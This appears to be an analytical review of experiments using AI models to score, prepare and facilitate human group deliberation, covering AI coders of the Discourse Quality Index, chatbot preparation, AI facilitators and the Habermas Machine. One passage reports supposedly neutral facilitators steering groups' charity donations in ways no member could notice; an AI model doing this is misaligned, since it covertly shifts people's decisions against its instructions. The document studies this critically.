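Liu also read the models' rationales to see where they differed from the lead coder on counterarguments. In half of the 110 cases, the models recorded no counterargument because the speaker had not explicitly named an opposing position. Suppose Omar had written, "Most people should keep paying, so that we don't lose the evening buses." He would be answering Tom without mentioning him. A coder who remembers Tom's message might credit Omar with a counterargument, but a stricter coder would not. In another 28 cases, the models made what the lead coder's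 standard would count as the opposite mistake, treating a speaker's own "yes, but" as a reply to an opponent.

Liu blames the codebook's wording, which does not specify whether answering an objection nobody has raised counts. That seems right, since the four models gave one such speech three different codes. He recommends that people check the scores for counterarguments until someone rewrites the rule.

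### Why agreement between models is not enough

Shizgal and colleagues argue that agreement between models from different companies suggests that the criteria are reliable, because those models should have different biases. They say that they did not examine how these biases affected the scores. Their argument is only partly convincing, because language models learn from much of the same text and so may make the same mistakes.

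Suppose each model's error has a part that all the models share, with variance σₛ², and a part of its own, with variance σₒ². The average of *k* models then has an error variance of

σₛ² + σₒ²/*k*.

If both variances are 1, moving from one model to six reduces the total from 2 to about 1.17. Adding more models cannot bring it below 1. The shared errors also make the models agree with each other, which can make the scores look more reliable than they are.

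Liu's results for counterarguments may be an example. Every pair of models had an AC1 above 0.71, compared with 0.48 for the two human coders. The models mostly shared the second coder's strict reading of the rule, which is defensible, but their agreement does not make it correct. Their rationales matched their own codes in at least 88.5% of cases, but this does not show that the reading is correct either, because a model can explain a misreading consistently.

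Human coders can share a bias too, but researchers can reduce that risk by choosing coders with different political views, as Neblo and colleagues did. Nobody knows yet which combination of language models would be diverse in the same way.

### Text written by AI

The tests by Bosley, Liu and Shizgal and colleagues covered only human speech, so they do not show whether an AI coder would score a chatbot's message as a person would. This is a serious gap because chatbots tend to write politely and spell out their reasons. An AI coder might give such a message a high DQI score because it applied the rules correctly or because it favored a familiar style.

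Flechtner found that AQuA gave groups of language models an average score of 2.94, slightly below the 2.98 for human speakers at Europolis, so there is no sign that it favours AI text. The available evidence is weak, however. AQuA is a small model trained on human comments, and a modern chatbot used as a judge may behave differently. No human coders scored the same AI discussions, so the comparison also cannot separate bias in AQuA's scoring from real differences in quality.

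A better test would have a model rewrite human messages without changing the reasons they give. An AI coder and human coders would then score both versions without being told which was which. If the rewriting raised the AI coder's scores more than the human coders', the AI coder would be favouring the model's style.

Favouritism would not necessarily ruin an experiment. If an AI coder overrates every message by half a point, the difference between two conditions stays the same. The trouble starts when it overrates one condition more than the other:

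observed difference = true difference + (*b*₁ − *b*₀),

where *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the average errors with and without the AI's help. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, *b*₁ could be larger if participants borrowed the chatbot's phrasing. The second model that checked the scores might have the same taste, since it also came from Google.

To estimate the bias, human coders would have to score messages from both conditions without knowing which condition each message came from. A precise estimate takes many messages. If a coding error is typically about one point, checking 50 independent messages from each condition gives an estimate of *b*₁ − *b*₀ with a margin of error of about 0.39 points. With 500 from each, the margin falls to about 0.12.

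## AI support for individual speakers

An AI system can help people prepare for a discussion, or prompt them privately during it, without addressing the group. The transcript then contains only human messages, so researchers can apply the DQI to all of it. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT took this approach in an experiment published in October 2026, with the DQI as the primary outcome.

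### Seven minutes with a questioning chatbot

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three activities, and 1,173 Americans completed the study. Each participant first read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, answering the same reflection questions alone in writing, or watching an unrelated video. Finally, they discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three, each made up of people who had done the same activity. There were 128 chatbot groups, 132 writing groups and 131 video groups.

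The chatbot, which ran on gemma-4-31b-it, had instructions to reply in two or three sentences and never to praise, criticise or persuade. It could ask people to explain step by step how the policy would work, and it could raise one opposing consideration, but not several in a row, which might have made people defensive. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested a search. In the last two minutes it was supposed to sum up the person's view.

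The table shows the differences in average DQI points per message, with Cohen's *d* in brackets.

| Comparison | All groups (391) | Opposing views (303) | One-sided (88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and video | 0.23 (0.31) | 0.27 (0.38) | 0.03 (0.04) |
| Chatbot and writing | 0.19 (0.27) | 0.22 (0.30) | 0.05 (0.07) |
| Writing and video | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.05 (0.08) | −0.02 (−0.04) |

The chatbot groups scored significantly higher than the writing and video groups, both overall and where members had opposing views. Participants in the writing condition had the same questions and the same seven minutes as those who used the chatbot, but their groups scored about the same as the video groups, so time to think can't explain the chatbot's advantage.

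The researchers found no gain in one-sided groups. The evidence that the two kinds of group differ is weaker than it looks, although it makes sense that preparing for disagreement helps most when somebody disagrees. The 95% confidence interval for the one-sided groups runs from −0.27 to 0.32, which includes the gain in the other groups. The published intervals imply a difference of about 0.24 points between the two gains, with a margin of error of about 0.35. The topic may also be part of the explanation, because about three quarters of the one-sided groups were discussing public broadcasting.

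In surveys taken before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot rated their understanding of the other side's reasons 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had watched the video. People who had written alone rated their understanding of the policy 0.30 points lower than the video group did, and held slightly more extreme views.

After the discussion, none of the survey differences between the chatbot and video groups was statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the discussion gave everyone else what the chatbot had already given its users. The timing of opinion change fits this idea. Before the discussion, 30% of the chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of the video group, whose ratings then changed more during the discussion. But the gap in understanding the other side only fell from 0.24 to 0.21, and the gap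 in empathy rose from 0.12 to 0.24. The margins of error had widened, so it is hard to tell how much the differences really shrank.

### What the gain looks like in the messages

The chatbot and video groups differed significantly in total DQI score but not in any of the seven categories. All seven differences were zero or positive, and they added up to 0.23 points, mostly from respect toward counterarguments (0.08), level of justification (0.06) and constructive politics (0.05). Compared with writing alone, the chatbot significantly improved justification (*d* = 0.27, p = 0.035). However, the researchers made 21 such comparisons without correcting for their number, and about one would be expected to reach that level by chance.

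A typical group sent about 27 messages, about 20 of them relevant to the policy. A gain of 0.23 points per relevant message adds up to between four and five points over the whole discussion. For example, one person might acknowledge an objection they would otherwise have ignored (2 points), and another might give an incomplete reason instead of none (1 point). In half of the groups, someone might also propose a compromise (2 points). Most of the other messages would be no better than before.

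Li and colleagues quote some much larger contrasts. Bare positions such as "I'm against it" score at the bottom of the scale. One participant near the top accepted the advantages of facial recognition but called live scanning "too wide a dragnet", and suggested searches with a warrant after a crime instead. The researchers also compare two pairs of participants. The chatbot user averaged 6.23 and the person who wrote alone 4.50 in one pair, and 7.40 and 3.80 in the other. These gaps are about 8 and 16 times the average effect, so the examples illustrate what scores well on the DQI but not the chatbot's usual effect.

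The second pair also raises a question about what the score means. Both people strongly opposed facial recognition before and after the discussion. The chatbot user told the group that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people, but that the loss of privacy mattered more. The other participant asked what would happen if the system misidentified someone as a criminal, and described local police using cameras to stalk their wives and exes. The chatbot user's style is more balanced and earns more DQI points, but the other participant raised a serious risk that the group needed to consider.

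### How well the AI coder did

Li and colleagues checked the AI coder, which was the same model as the chatbot, by having Gemini 3.1 Pro score all 10,486 messages with the same instructions. The two models' average scores for the 391 groups had a high correlation of 0.88. However, Gemini is not a fully independent check, because Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page describes the Gemma models as "built from Gemini 3 research and technology".

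The researchers also recruited people online to score 108 messages, 36 from each condition. Three people scored each message after reading the discussion up to that point. Their majority label for whether a message was relevant matched Gemma's for 93.5% of messages. On the 89 messages that both labeled relevant, the human and Gemma total scores correlated at 0.70 and were within one point of each other for 48% of them.

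| Category | Gain over video | Same code as Gemini | Same code as humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.00 | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| Level of justification | 0.06 | 76.2% | 60.7% |
| Content of justifications | 0.01 | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Respect toward groups | 0.02 | 92.6% | 73.0% |
| Respect toward demands | 0.01 | 90.8% | 77.5% |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0.08 | 79.4% | 42.7% |
| Constructive politics | 0.05 | 90.0% | 51.7% |

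Gemma matched the human codes least often in the three categories that account for most of the gain, partly because codes in the other categories hardly vary. For respect toward groups, Gemma and the humans gave the same code in 73% of cases, but the correlation between their codes was only 0.05.

Random coding errors are unlikely to have produced the effect. The greater risk is that Gemma overrated messages from chatbot users in particular. Li and colleagues do not report errors by condition, and 36 messages per condition would be too few to show whether it did. Even if Gemma's totals were typically off by only one point, the margin of error for the difference in bias between conditions would be about 0.46 points, twice the size of the effect.

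They also report the effect only with Gemma's scores. They could easily recalculate it with Gemini's, since Gemini has already scored every message. Scores from another company's model would be a better test, and a few hundred human-coded messages from each condition would be better still.

### Longer messages and borrowed words

People in the three conditions sent similar numbers of messages, and the share of messages that were off topic was also similar. Li and colleagues do not report how long the messages were, although length could affect the scores.

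Studies of other tasks differ on how much length affects an AI judge's scores, which is why it needs checking. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), an AI judge scored AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers 0.65 points higher than human-written ones, and adjusting for length removed about three quarters of that difference. But in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges gave nearly the same average score to answers from two models, Sonnet 5 and 5.6 Luna, although Sonnet 5's were more than twice as long. Longer answers to the same question did tend to score higher, apparently because they met more of the criteria.

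The same could be true of the DQI, because two complete justifications take more words than one. If the chatbot users wrote more because they had more reasons to give, adjusting for length would remove part of a real improvement. A better check would be to test whether Gemma rates long messages higher than human coders do.

Longer messages could also raise the score without any improvement in reasoning. The group's score is an average over messages, so someone who puts a demand, a reason and a concession into one message will usually score higher than someone who sends them in three separate messages. If talking to the chatbot encouraged people to write in full paragraphs, their groups would score higher for the same arguments.

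Borrowed phrasing is harder to rule out. The chatbot was supposed to end with a summary, so many people probably entered the discussion having just read a tidy summary of their own view, written by the model that would later score their messages. They may also have borrowed arguments. The chatbot told the facial recognition opponent that a supporter might stress identifying suspects quickly, and that participant later mentioned catching criminals to the group. But the person who had written alone had also noted that the technology could help to find criminals and missing people, and never mentioned this in the discussion. The chatbot may have helped people to use opposing arguments they already knew.

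Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, found a similar improvement in a study of 44 students. The students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, while GPT-4.1 predicted how much support each draft would get from 90 people whom an AI had interviewed. Some students could also listen to clips of those people explaining their views. Those students' final statements acknowledged other perspectives significantly more, on a scoring scheme based partly on the DQI. People would be expected to mention opposing views more after hearing them, and the students never had to discuss the policies with anyone.

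Two results in the experiment by Li and colleagues suggest that style does not explain the whole gain. The writing groups had also practised putting their views into words, but they did not improve. Polished phrasing should also have raised scores in one-sided groups, where the estimated gain was close to zero, though imprecise. The chatbot probably did improve the discussions somewhat, but the true effect could be noticeably smaller than 0.31.

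*Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025) describes a registered trial that could help show whether a chatbot improves people's reasoning or only their wording. Participants write an argument about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns, and both human and AI coders score it. Beforehand, some participants talk to a chatbot that asks them questions, while others write alone, wait, or get help from a chatbot that only corrects their grammar and wording. If the participants who got only these corrections scored as high as those who were questioned, better wording would be enough to explain the improvement. The trial covers individual arguments, not group discussions, and the registration, last updated in August 2025, lists no results.

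### Prompting people who have gone quiet

On the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, small groups talk by video without a human moderator, and anyone who has been silent for three minutes gets a private pop-up inviting them to speak. The pop-up may lead more people to take part, but their contributions might be worse if they had nothing to say. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* tested this in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate the contributions.

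The researchers first compared GPT-4 with eight research assistants on 30 statements from a 2021 deliberation. All nine raters scored each statement from 1 to 5 for justification, new ideas, building on earlier statements, and its likely effect on the discussion that followed. The justification score covered only whether the statement gave examples or anecdotes, which on their own would earn a 1 on the DQI.

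Agreement among the human assistants was weak to moderate, and their ratings of the same statement typically varied by about a point. GPT-4's ratings were closer to the average of the remaining assistants than a single assistant's were on all four criteria, and closer than a pair's on three. The ratings of groups of three assistants were always closer than GPT-4's. Doing better than one assistant is a fairly low standard, given how much the assistants disagreed. GPT-4 also rated statements 0.64 points lower than the assistants did for examples, and 0.31 points higher for their likely effect on the discussion.

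The platform skipped some pop-ups at random, which allowed their effect to be measured. People made a request to speak within 30 seconds of 2,929 of the 27,899 pop-ups shown (10.5%) and 332 of the 5,222 skipped (6.4%). The pop-ups raised the request rate by 65% in relative terms, but produced about one extra request for every 24 shown. The first pop-up a person received had the largest effect, and by the fourth, people were no more likely to ask to speak than after a skipped one.

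GPT-4's average ratings were 0.03 to 0.07 points higher for contributions after a pop-up than for those after a skipped pop-up. The researchers conclude that the pop-ups produce more ideas without lowering quality. This is plausible, but the study rules out only a large drop in quality, because the averages include many people who would have spoken anyway. Only about 39% of the contributions after a pop-up would not have happened without it. If those were rated 0.25 points lower than the rest, the average would fall by only about 0.1, which would be hard to detect with just 301 contributions after skipped pop-ups.

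GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the platform is still in use. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) count more than 30,000 participants by the end of 2025. They describe the 2024 ratings as a "(somewhat noisy) estimate" that researchers can produce shortly after an event. The earlier study proposed using such ratings to adjust discussions as they happen. The live uses of AI that Gelauff and colleagues list are transcription, estimates of how toxic or relevant a contribution is, and a record of which arguments the group has discussed. The list does not include quality scores. A human supervisor decides how to handle a contribution that the system flags as toxic.

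The AI uses the record of arguments in its pop-ups, some of which ask what the person thinks of the argument the group has discussed least. Experts have vetted these arguments in advance, so the AI only chooses which one to show. These pop-ups may bring neglected views into the discussion, but they complicate the scoring, because a participant who answers one could earn DQI points for addressing a counterargument that nobody in the group had raised.

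## AI facilitators in live group discussion

Three large experiments have compared groups that had an AI facilitator with groups that did not. Facilitated groups made the right decision more often in only one of them. In another, the facilitator changed how much money a charity received without bringing people any closer together.

### From reading the chat to posting a message

In the simplest design, the AI posts at fixed intervals. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), software sent the whole transcript and the time remaining to OpenAI's GPT-4o every 90 seconds and posted the reply to the group, with no option for the model to skip a turn. The model was instructed to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and to keep a running tally of pros and cons.

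Córdova and colleagues used GPT-5's own scores to determine when it would intervene. Their software checked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment: a summary, a nudge to someone who had gone quiet, and a devil's advocate message that challenged an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message in fewer than 75 words. If anyone had posted in the meantime, the software discarded the message and started again.

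Suppose Kim and Omar are working out how to make buses free for people on low incomes, and Tom hasn't written anything for nine messages. GPT-5 might score a summary at 40, a nudge at 85 and an objection at 60. The group would then see only the nudge, which might be a question to Tom about the evening buses.

Parisi and colleagues had Gemini fill in a form each time it could respond, giving its reasoning, whether it should respond, and a draft message. They instructed it to stay silent if unsure. One version of the facilitator mainly summarised. The other, which the researchers call principles-based, first had to pick from a list of six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, each paired with a remedy.

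Alsobay and colleagues distinguish process interventions, which organise a discussion, from content interventions, which add judgements or information. In practice the two overlap, since a devil's advocate message that makes the case for a different job candidate adds an argument even if every fact in it came from the chat. Other systems add content deliberately and come close to being participants. The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) raised arguments that nobody in the group had mentioned, and the range of arguments grew even when participants knew that it was an AI. *Consensus or Diversity?* describes a comparison of two facilitators in Dutch discussions of climate policy, one that summarises and one that speaks for missing perspectives.

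### Agreement about the charity money

The 879 participants in the charity experiment divided $7,200 of real donations. Each group completed three rounds with three different charities in each, and members privately entered their preferred split before and after each chat. In the first study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini each facilitated one round for each of 68 groups, using the same short prompt. In the second, 225 groups had one round with the summarising version of Gemini, one with the principles-based version, and one with no facilitator.

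The main outcome was how much agreement rose from the first private split to the second. Parisi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, rescaled so that 100 means three identical splits. Agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the principles-based version. Neither version differed significantly from no facilitator.

The researchers planned the size of each study with the formula

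*G* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²,

where *G* is the number of groups and *d* is the smallest effect they wanted to detect. The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They divided the usual 5% level by the number of comparisons, which makes *z*₁ 2.394 for the three comparisons in the first study and 2.241 for the two in the second.

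The first study needed 86 groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35, since (2.394 + 0.842)² / 0.35² ≈ 85.5. The second needed 264 groups for the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.19. Only 68 groups finished the first study and 225 finished the second, which lowered those chances to about 69% and 73%.

A bigger problem is that most groups had little room to improve. Without a facilitator, groups averaged 80.7 out of 100, and at least half of these rounds ended in perfect agreement. A facilitator could therefore have raised the average by at most about 19 points. If a group's results in different rounds were unrelated, the second study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine points, which is nearly half of that maximum.

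The incentive probably contributed to this ceiling, because groups that agreed more had more influence over the money. The result is decent evidence that facilitation adds little when strangers already want to agree, but weak evidence about groups with a real conflict.

### How a neutral facilitator can steer

To check whether the facilitator steered groups toward particular charities, Parisi and colleagues compared the average share each charity received with and without a facilitator. Agreement scores can't show steering, because a group that agrees on a 50/50/0 split scores the same as one that agrees on 20/40/40.

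The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the summariser and 5.5 points less with the principles-based version. An equal split would give each charity a third of the money, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an equal share. Both differences were statistically significant, but the analysis was exploratory. Each group discussed each charity only once, so these averages come from about 75 groups per condition. If the test counted each group's three members separately, it overstated the evidence, because people who have just agreed on a split enter the same numbers.

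Based on the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the facilitators kept restating splits participants had proposed. An unusual proposal could then become the split everyone adjusted from. Gemini did something similar when it turned Bear's remark about 50/50/0 into a proposal. This explanation is plausible, but it should apply most to the summariser, and the other version produced the larger shift. However, the difference between the two shifts is small enough to be noise.

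Groups in the first study also gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare when Gemini facilitated than unfacilitated groups did. This evidence is weaker because the first study had no unfacilitated rounds, so the comparison groups came from outside it.

A facilitator can steer a group without making its decision worse. A good question may change where the money goes, and people might endorse the change if they knew about it. The steering in the charity experiment is a problem because the facilitator was supposed to be neutral and nobody in a group could have noticed the effect, which shows up only in averages over many groups.

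### Feeling included

Participants explaining why they preferred a facilitator mentioned inclusion in 90 comments about the summariser and 106 about the principles-based version. Those who preferred no facilitator never mentioned inclusion and mostly wrote that their group already agreed.

The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion" because the inequality of turns hardly changed. The principles-based facilitator chose to invite a quiet member 251 times in 225 rounds, though not every choice led to a message. The variance in turns was still only 0.08 lower than without a facilitator, but with standard errors of about 0.2, a moderate improvement remains possible. Members also wrote slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, 14 per round instead of 15.

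The surveys after each round don't show greater inclusion either. On a five-point scale, people rated how heard they felt at 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. The evidence for perceived inclusion therefore comes from people explaining why they liked the facilitator, when they would be expected to name its good points.

Turn counts also miss some kinds of inclusion. If Tom writes one message and the facilitator gets Kim and Omar to answer it, Tom gains influence without taking more turns. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with GPT-4o and in 39% of groups without a facilitator. The least active member contributed 0.41 more facts on average, while the most active member's contribution did not increase. A count of turns could have missed this change, which is better evidence of inclusion than praise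 in a survey.

### More facts but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task. Each group had ten minutes to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Each city had ten facts, such as friendly residents or high humidity. If each advantage counts as 1 and each disadvantage as −1, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only about half of the 30 facts, chosen so that Myloria looked best to everyone.

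The study randomly assigned groups to one of four conditions: no facilitator, a single message at the start asking everyone to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator (*d* = 0.61). They did not write more messages, so their discussions contained more information per message. GPT-4o also identified which facts people had mentioned, but it had a fixed list to check against, which is easier than scoring the quality of an argument.

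The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Eldoron won in 31% of the groups without a facilitator and 23% of the groups with GPT-4o, a difference well within the margin of error. There seem to be two reasons. First, the new facts were spread across all three cities, so they hardly changed how the cities compared. If every group had decided by adding up the facts it mentioned, Eldoron would have won in 60% of the groups without a facilitator and 63% of the groups with GPT-4o. Second, many groups did not choose the city that their facts favoured. Facts about Myloria, everybody's initial favourite, were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the other cities.

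### The experiment in which decisions improved

Córdova and colleagues used a hiring task in which each candidate for a faculty job had ten ratings, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each. Everyone saw four of the ten ratings, and each member saw two more in private. As a result, one member started out favouring A, another B and the third C.

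GPT-5 did not know the ratings, but its prompt for the group version listed what kind of information each member held, for example that one knew about mentorship and teaching. It could therefore ask each member about the subject they knew, which a facilitator in an ordinary meeting often could not do.

The group and private versions both raised the share of groups that decided correctly from 32.6% to 56.5%, but the private version seems to have done so without spreading more information among members. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 private ratings of candidate A without a facilitator, 1.9 with the private version and 2.3 with the group version. Only the increase with the group version was significant. All three members ended up with enough information to identify A in 15 of the unaided groups, 12 of the groups with the private version and 19 of those with the group version.

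The explanation may be that the researchers counted a group as successful only if all three members voted for A. Córdova and colleagues' odds ratios imply that all three members voted alike in 23 of the 46 unaided groups, 37 of the groups with private facilitation and 38 of those with group facilitation.

| Groups | No facilitator | Private | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted unanimously | 23 | 37 | 38 |
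| Unanimous and correct | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Unanimous groups that were correct | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous groups were therefore hardly more likely to be right with a facilitator, but there were many more of them. The increase still counts in the facilitator's favour, because it added 11 correct groups and only three or four wrong ones. But some of the unaided groups that split may have voted two to one for A, so counting majority decisions could make the improvement look smaller.

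### Why the two results differ

In the city experiment, the success rate was about 9 percentage points lower with GPT-4o than without a facilitator. In the hiring experiment, it was about 24 points higher with GPT-5 than without a facilitator. These effects differ by about 33 points, with a margin of error of about 25 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
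|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| When the facilitator posts | Every 90 seconds and on request | When an intervention scores above 70 |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
| Members' first choices | All favour the same wrong city | Each favours a different candidate, one of them correct |
| How to identify the best option | Weigh advantages and disadvantages | Count the "exceptional" ratings |
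| Pay | Flat | $1.50 bonus each for a unanimous correct vote |
| Success | A majority report that the group chose the best city | All three vote for the best candidate |

GPT-5 is the stronger model and may have summarised more accurately or chosen better moments to speak. But groups with GPT-4o mentioned more facts and still chose the wrong city, so a better model would have had to help them use those facts.

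The difference between the tasks seems more important. In the city experiment, a group had to give up a choice that everyone had started with. In the hiring experiment, members disagreed from the beginning, so they had to compare candidates, and one member was already arguing for the right one. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that giving every member the same wrong favourite would have made the hiring task harder.

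The hiring task also suited the facilitator well because the correct answer was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, and GPT-5's summaries listed how many of these the group had mentioned for each candidate. A group that read a complete summary had very little left to work out. GPT-4o could list the pros and cons of each city, but the group still had to decide whether friendly residents made up for humidity.

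A devil's advocate might have been useful in the city experiment, because most groups there needed a reason to doubt Myloria. How much it contributed to the hiring result is less clear. In the group version, 76% of participants saw a devil's advocate message, compared with 56% in the private version, but the two versions had the same success rate. Facilitated groups in both versions could get all three kinds of intervention, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

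Group size could also matter. A group of five has more to say in ten minutes than a group of three. GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, which is a lot to read in a fast chat, and some participants complained that the messages interrupted them or made them feel rushed.

The bonus alone can't explain the improvement, because unaided hiring groups could earn it too. But it may have made people more willing to act on a summary, and it gave them a direct reason to vote together. The scoring in the city experiment left little room for that kind of improvement, because members reported the group's decision instead of casting their own votes, and in about 90% of groups all the reports matched.

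The most likely explanation is therefore that facilitation helps groups settle on an answer when somebody already supports the right one and there is a clear way to check it. Researchers could test this by giving the GPT-5 facilitator the city task and then changing one feature at a time. Most political decisions resemble the city task more than the hiring task, because people have to weigh considerations without an agreed way to trade one off against another.

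### What the experiments measured

Parisi and colleagues measured agreement, Alsobay and colleagues counted facts, and Córdova and colleagues counted correct unanimous votes. None of these experiments used the DQI as its main outcome, but Li and colleagues did when they tested a chatbot that prepared speakers.

Parisi and colleagues also counted words that often accompany reasoning, such as "because" and "therefore". Participants in the second study used about 2.8 per round without a facilitator, 2.8 with the summariser and 2.7 with the principles-based version. This is a very crude measure, since the list also includes "so" and "think", but it gives no sign that people justified their views more with either facilitator. The principles-based result is slightly disappointing, because agreement without justification was the problem that facilitator diagnosed most often.

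Córdova and colleagues had people code the function of each message, with kappas between 0.66 and 0.79. For the same total number of messages, facilitated groups sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice than unfacilitated groups did. A DQI coder might score some of these as demands, but would discard most of the messages that hidden-profile tasks depend on. For example, "A is exceptional in teaching" contains no demand because it proposes nothing, whereas "Let's pick A, who has the most exceptional ratings" contains a demand and a complete reason. The DQI would therefore miss much of the information sharing that these facilitators were meant to encourage.

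It would better suit the charity chats, where people proposed splits and sometimes gave reasons for them. A researcher could still score the human messages in those transcripts.

### Learning from earlier discussions

The facilitators in all three experiments followed instructions written by the researchers. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to have a language model work out the instructions itself. They first recorded 432 discussions by 144 groups of three, facilitated by Gemini 3 Flash. Each group discussed a policy, negotiated over money and chose a charity, and the researchers had written a separate prompt for each task.

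The learning process began with an empty list of rules. A model read ten discussions at a time, along with participants' survey answers and the outcomes, and used the lessons it drew to add, edit or remove rules. To test the new list, the software took moments from other recorded discussions and generated a facilitator's response under the new rules and the previous ones. A second model judged which response was better, and those judgements informed the next round of edits. After 30 rounds, the list had 53 rules.

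Many of the rules require restraint, such as staying silent while people are exchanging messages quickly. Others favour asking one person one question over suggesting a set of numbers, because the numbers might influence the decision. That is a sensible response to the kind of steering that Parisi and colleagues found.

The method depends on the judge knowing what a good intervention is, and people don't agree on that. The researchers showed 20 annotators pairs of possible moves at 50 moments and collected four votes on each pair. Two annotators judging the same pair agreed only 47% of the time. If they had to choose one of the two moves, random choices would have agreed about 50% of the time. If they could also call a tie, chance agreement would be lower, but 47% would still be poor.

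With its first set of criteria, the judge agreed with the annotators' majority view at a kappa of only 0.29. When the researchers used this judge for learning, the result was a rule that the facilitator should speak after a fixed number of messages, which no annotator had asked for. They studied the disagreements and rewrote the criteria so that the judge first decided what state the discussion was in, such as productive, confused or stalled, and kappa rose to 0.70. That figure appears to come from the same 50 moments that guided the rewriting, so agreement on new ones could be lower. The majority view of four annotators who often disagree is also an unreliable standard.

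On recorded discussions not used in learning, the judge preferred the learned facilitator's move to the original one in 61.4% of 736 decisions, counting ties as half. Liu and colleagues then tried the learned facilitator with 154 new groups. It wrote 29% fewer words than the original facilitators, and participants reported less friction, 1.42 compared with 1.60 on a five-point scale. Psychological safety, the main outcome, rose from 4.62 to 4.67, an increase that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

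The groups were recruited at different times, not assigned at random, so differences between the participants could explain some of the results. The second set of participants started out less enthusiastic about AI facilitators. The quieter facilitator may also have led to more budgeting errors in the negotiation. Among groups that agreed on a deal, the share whose numbers didn't add up to the available money rose from 2.3% to 8.7%. This was one of several outcomes tested, so the increase could be due to chance, but a short reminder would prevent this kind of mistake.

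### Comparisons with human facilitators

Only Alsobay and colleagues included human facilitators, who were ordinary participants with no training. They were given the same core instructions as GPT-4o and also had no information about the cities. Of the groups with a human facilitator, 30% chose the best city, and they mentioned about as many facts as groups without one.

The human facilitators were much less forceful than GPT-4o. They sent an average of nine messages of about nine words each, and addressed a particular member in a quarter of them, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, participants rated GPT-4o 0.41 points higher for encouraging people to share information and 0.59 points higher for summarising, but also 0.38 points more distracting. Some people were glad that it drew quiet members in, while others felt singled out. A trained facilitator would probably be better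 than a novice at judging who would welcome an invitation to speak.

None of the experiments in this section compared AI with trained human facilitators. Córdova and colleagues call that comparison an open question, and Parisi and colleagues point out that nobody hires a professional for a five-minute chat. Cost is a fair reason to use no facilitation as the baseline, since professionals in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. But citizens' assemblies do hire them, and an organiser who wants to replace them with AI can learn little from an experiment that compared AI with no facilitator. Participants on the Stanford platform rated AI-run sessions as highly as human-run ones, which is closer to the right comparison but covers only people's opinions.

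Such opinions also depend on what people have experienced. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an "AI penalty" in a German survey experiment, in which people expected deliberation to be worse when AI tools facilitated it than when humans did. Participants in the city experiment, by contrast, tended to prefer whichever arrangement they had just tried, including having no facilitator. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity* (Perrault and Zhang, 2019) found that, among 510 people who discussed population policy online in Singapore, those who had more moderation rated the procedure as less fair.

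## AI mediators that write a group's shared statement

An AI mediator writes the text that the group is supposed to agree on, rather than only managing a discussion. In the best-known system, the Habermas Machine, the members never speak to one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on people in the United Kingdom, mainly measuring whether members endorsed the statements and whether groups became less divided.

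### How the Habermas Machine works

The system imitates a caucus mediator, who meets each party privately before proposing something they might all accept. In the experiments, groups usually had five members, who each had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. If the question were whether buses should be free, Kim might write that fares stop people from taking jobs, and Tom might write that fares pay for the evening service.

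One language model turns these opinions into a set of candidate statements. A second, called the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote. The software then counts the predicted rankings as votes using the Schulze method, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains. If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins. The method also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which is useful when a language model drafts many similar texts.

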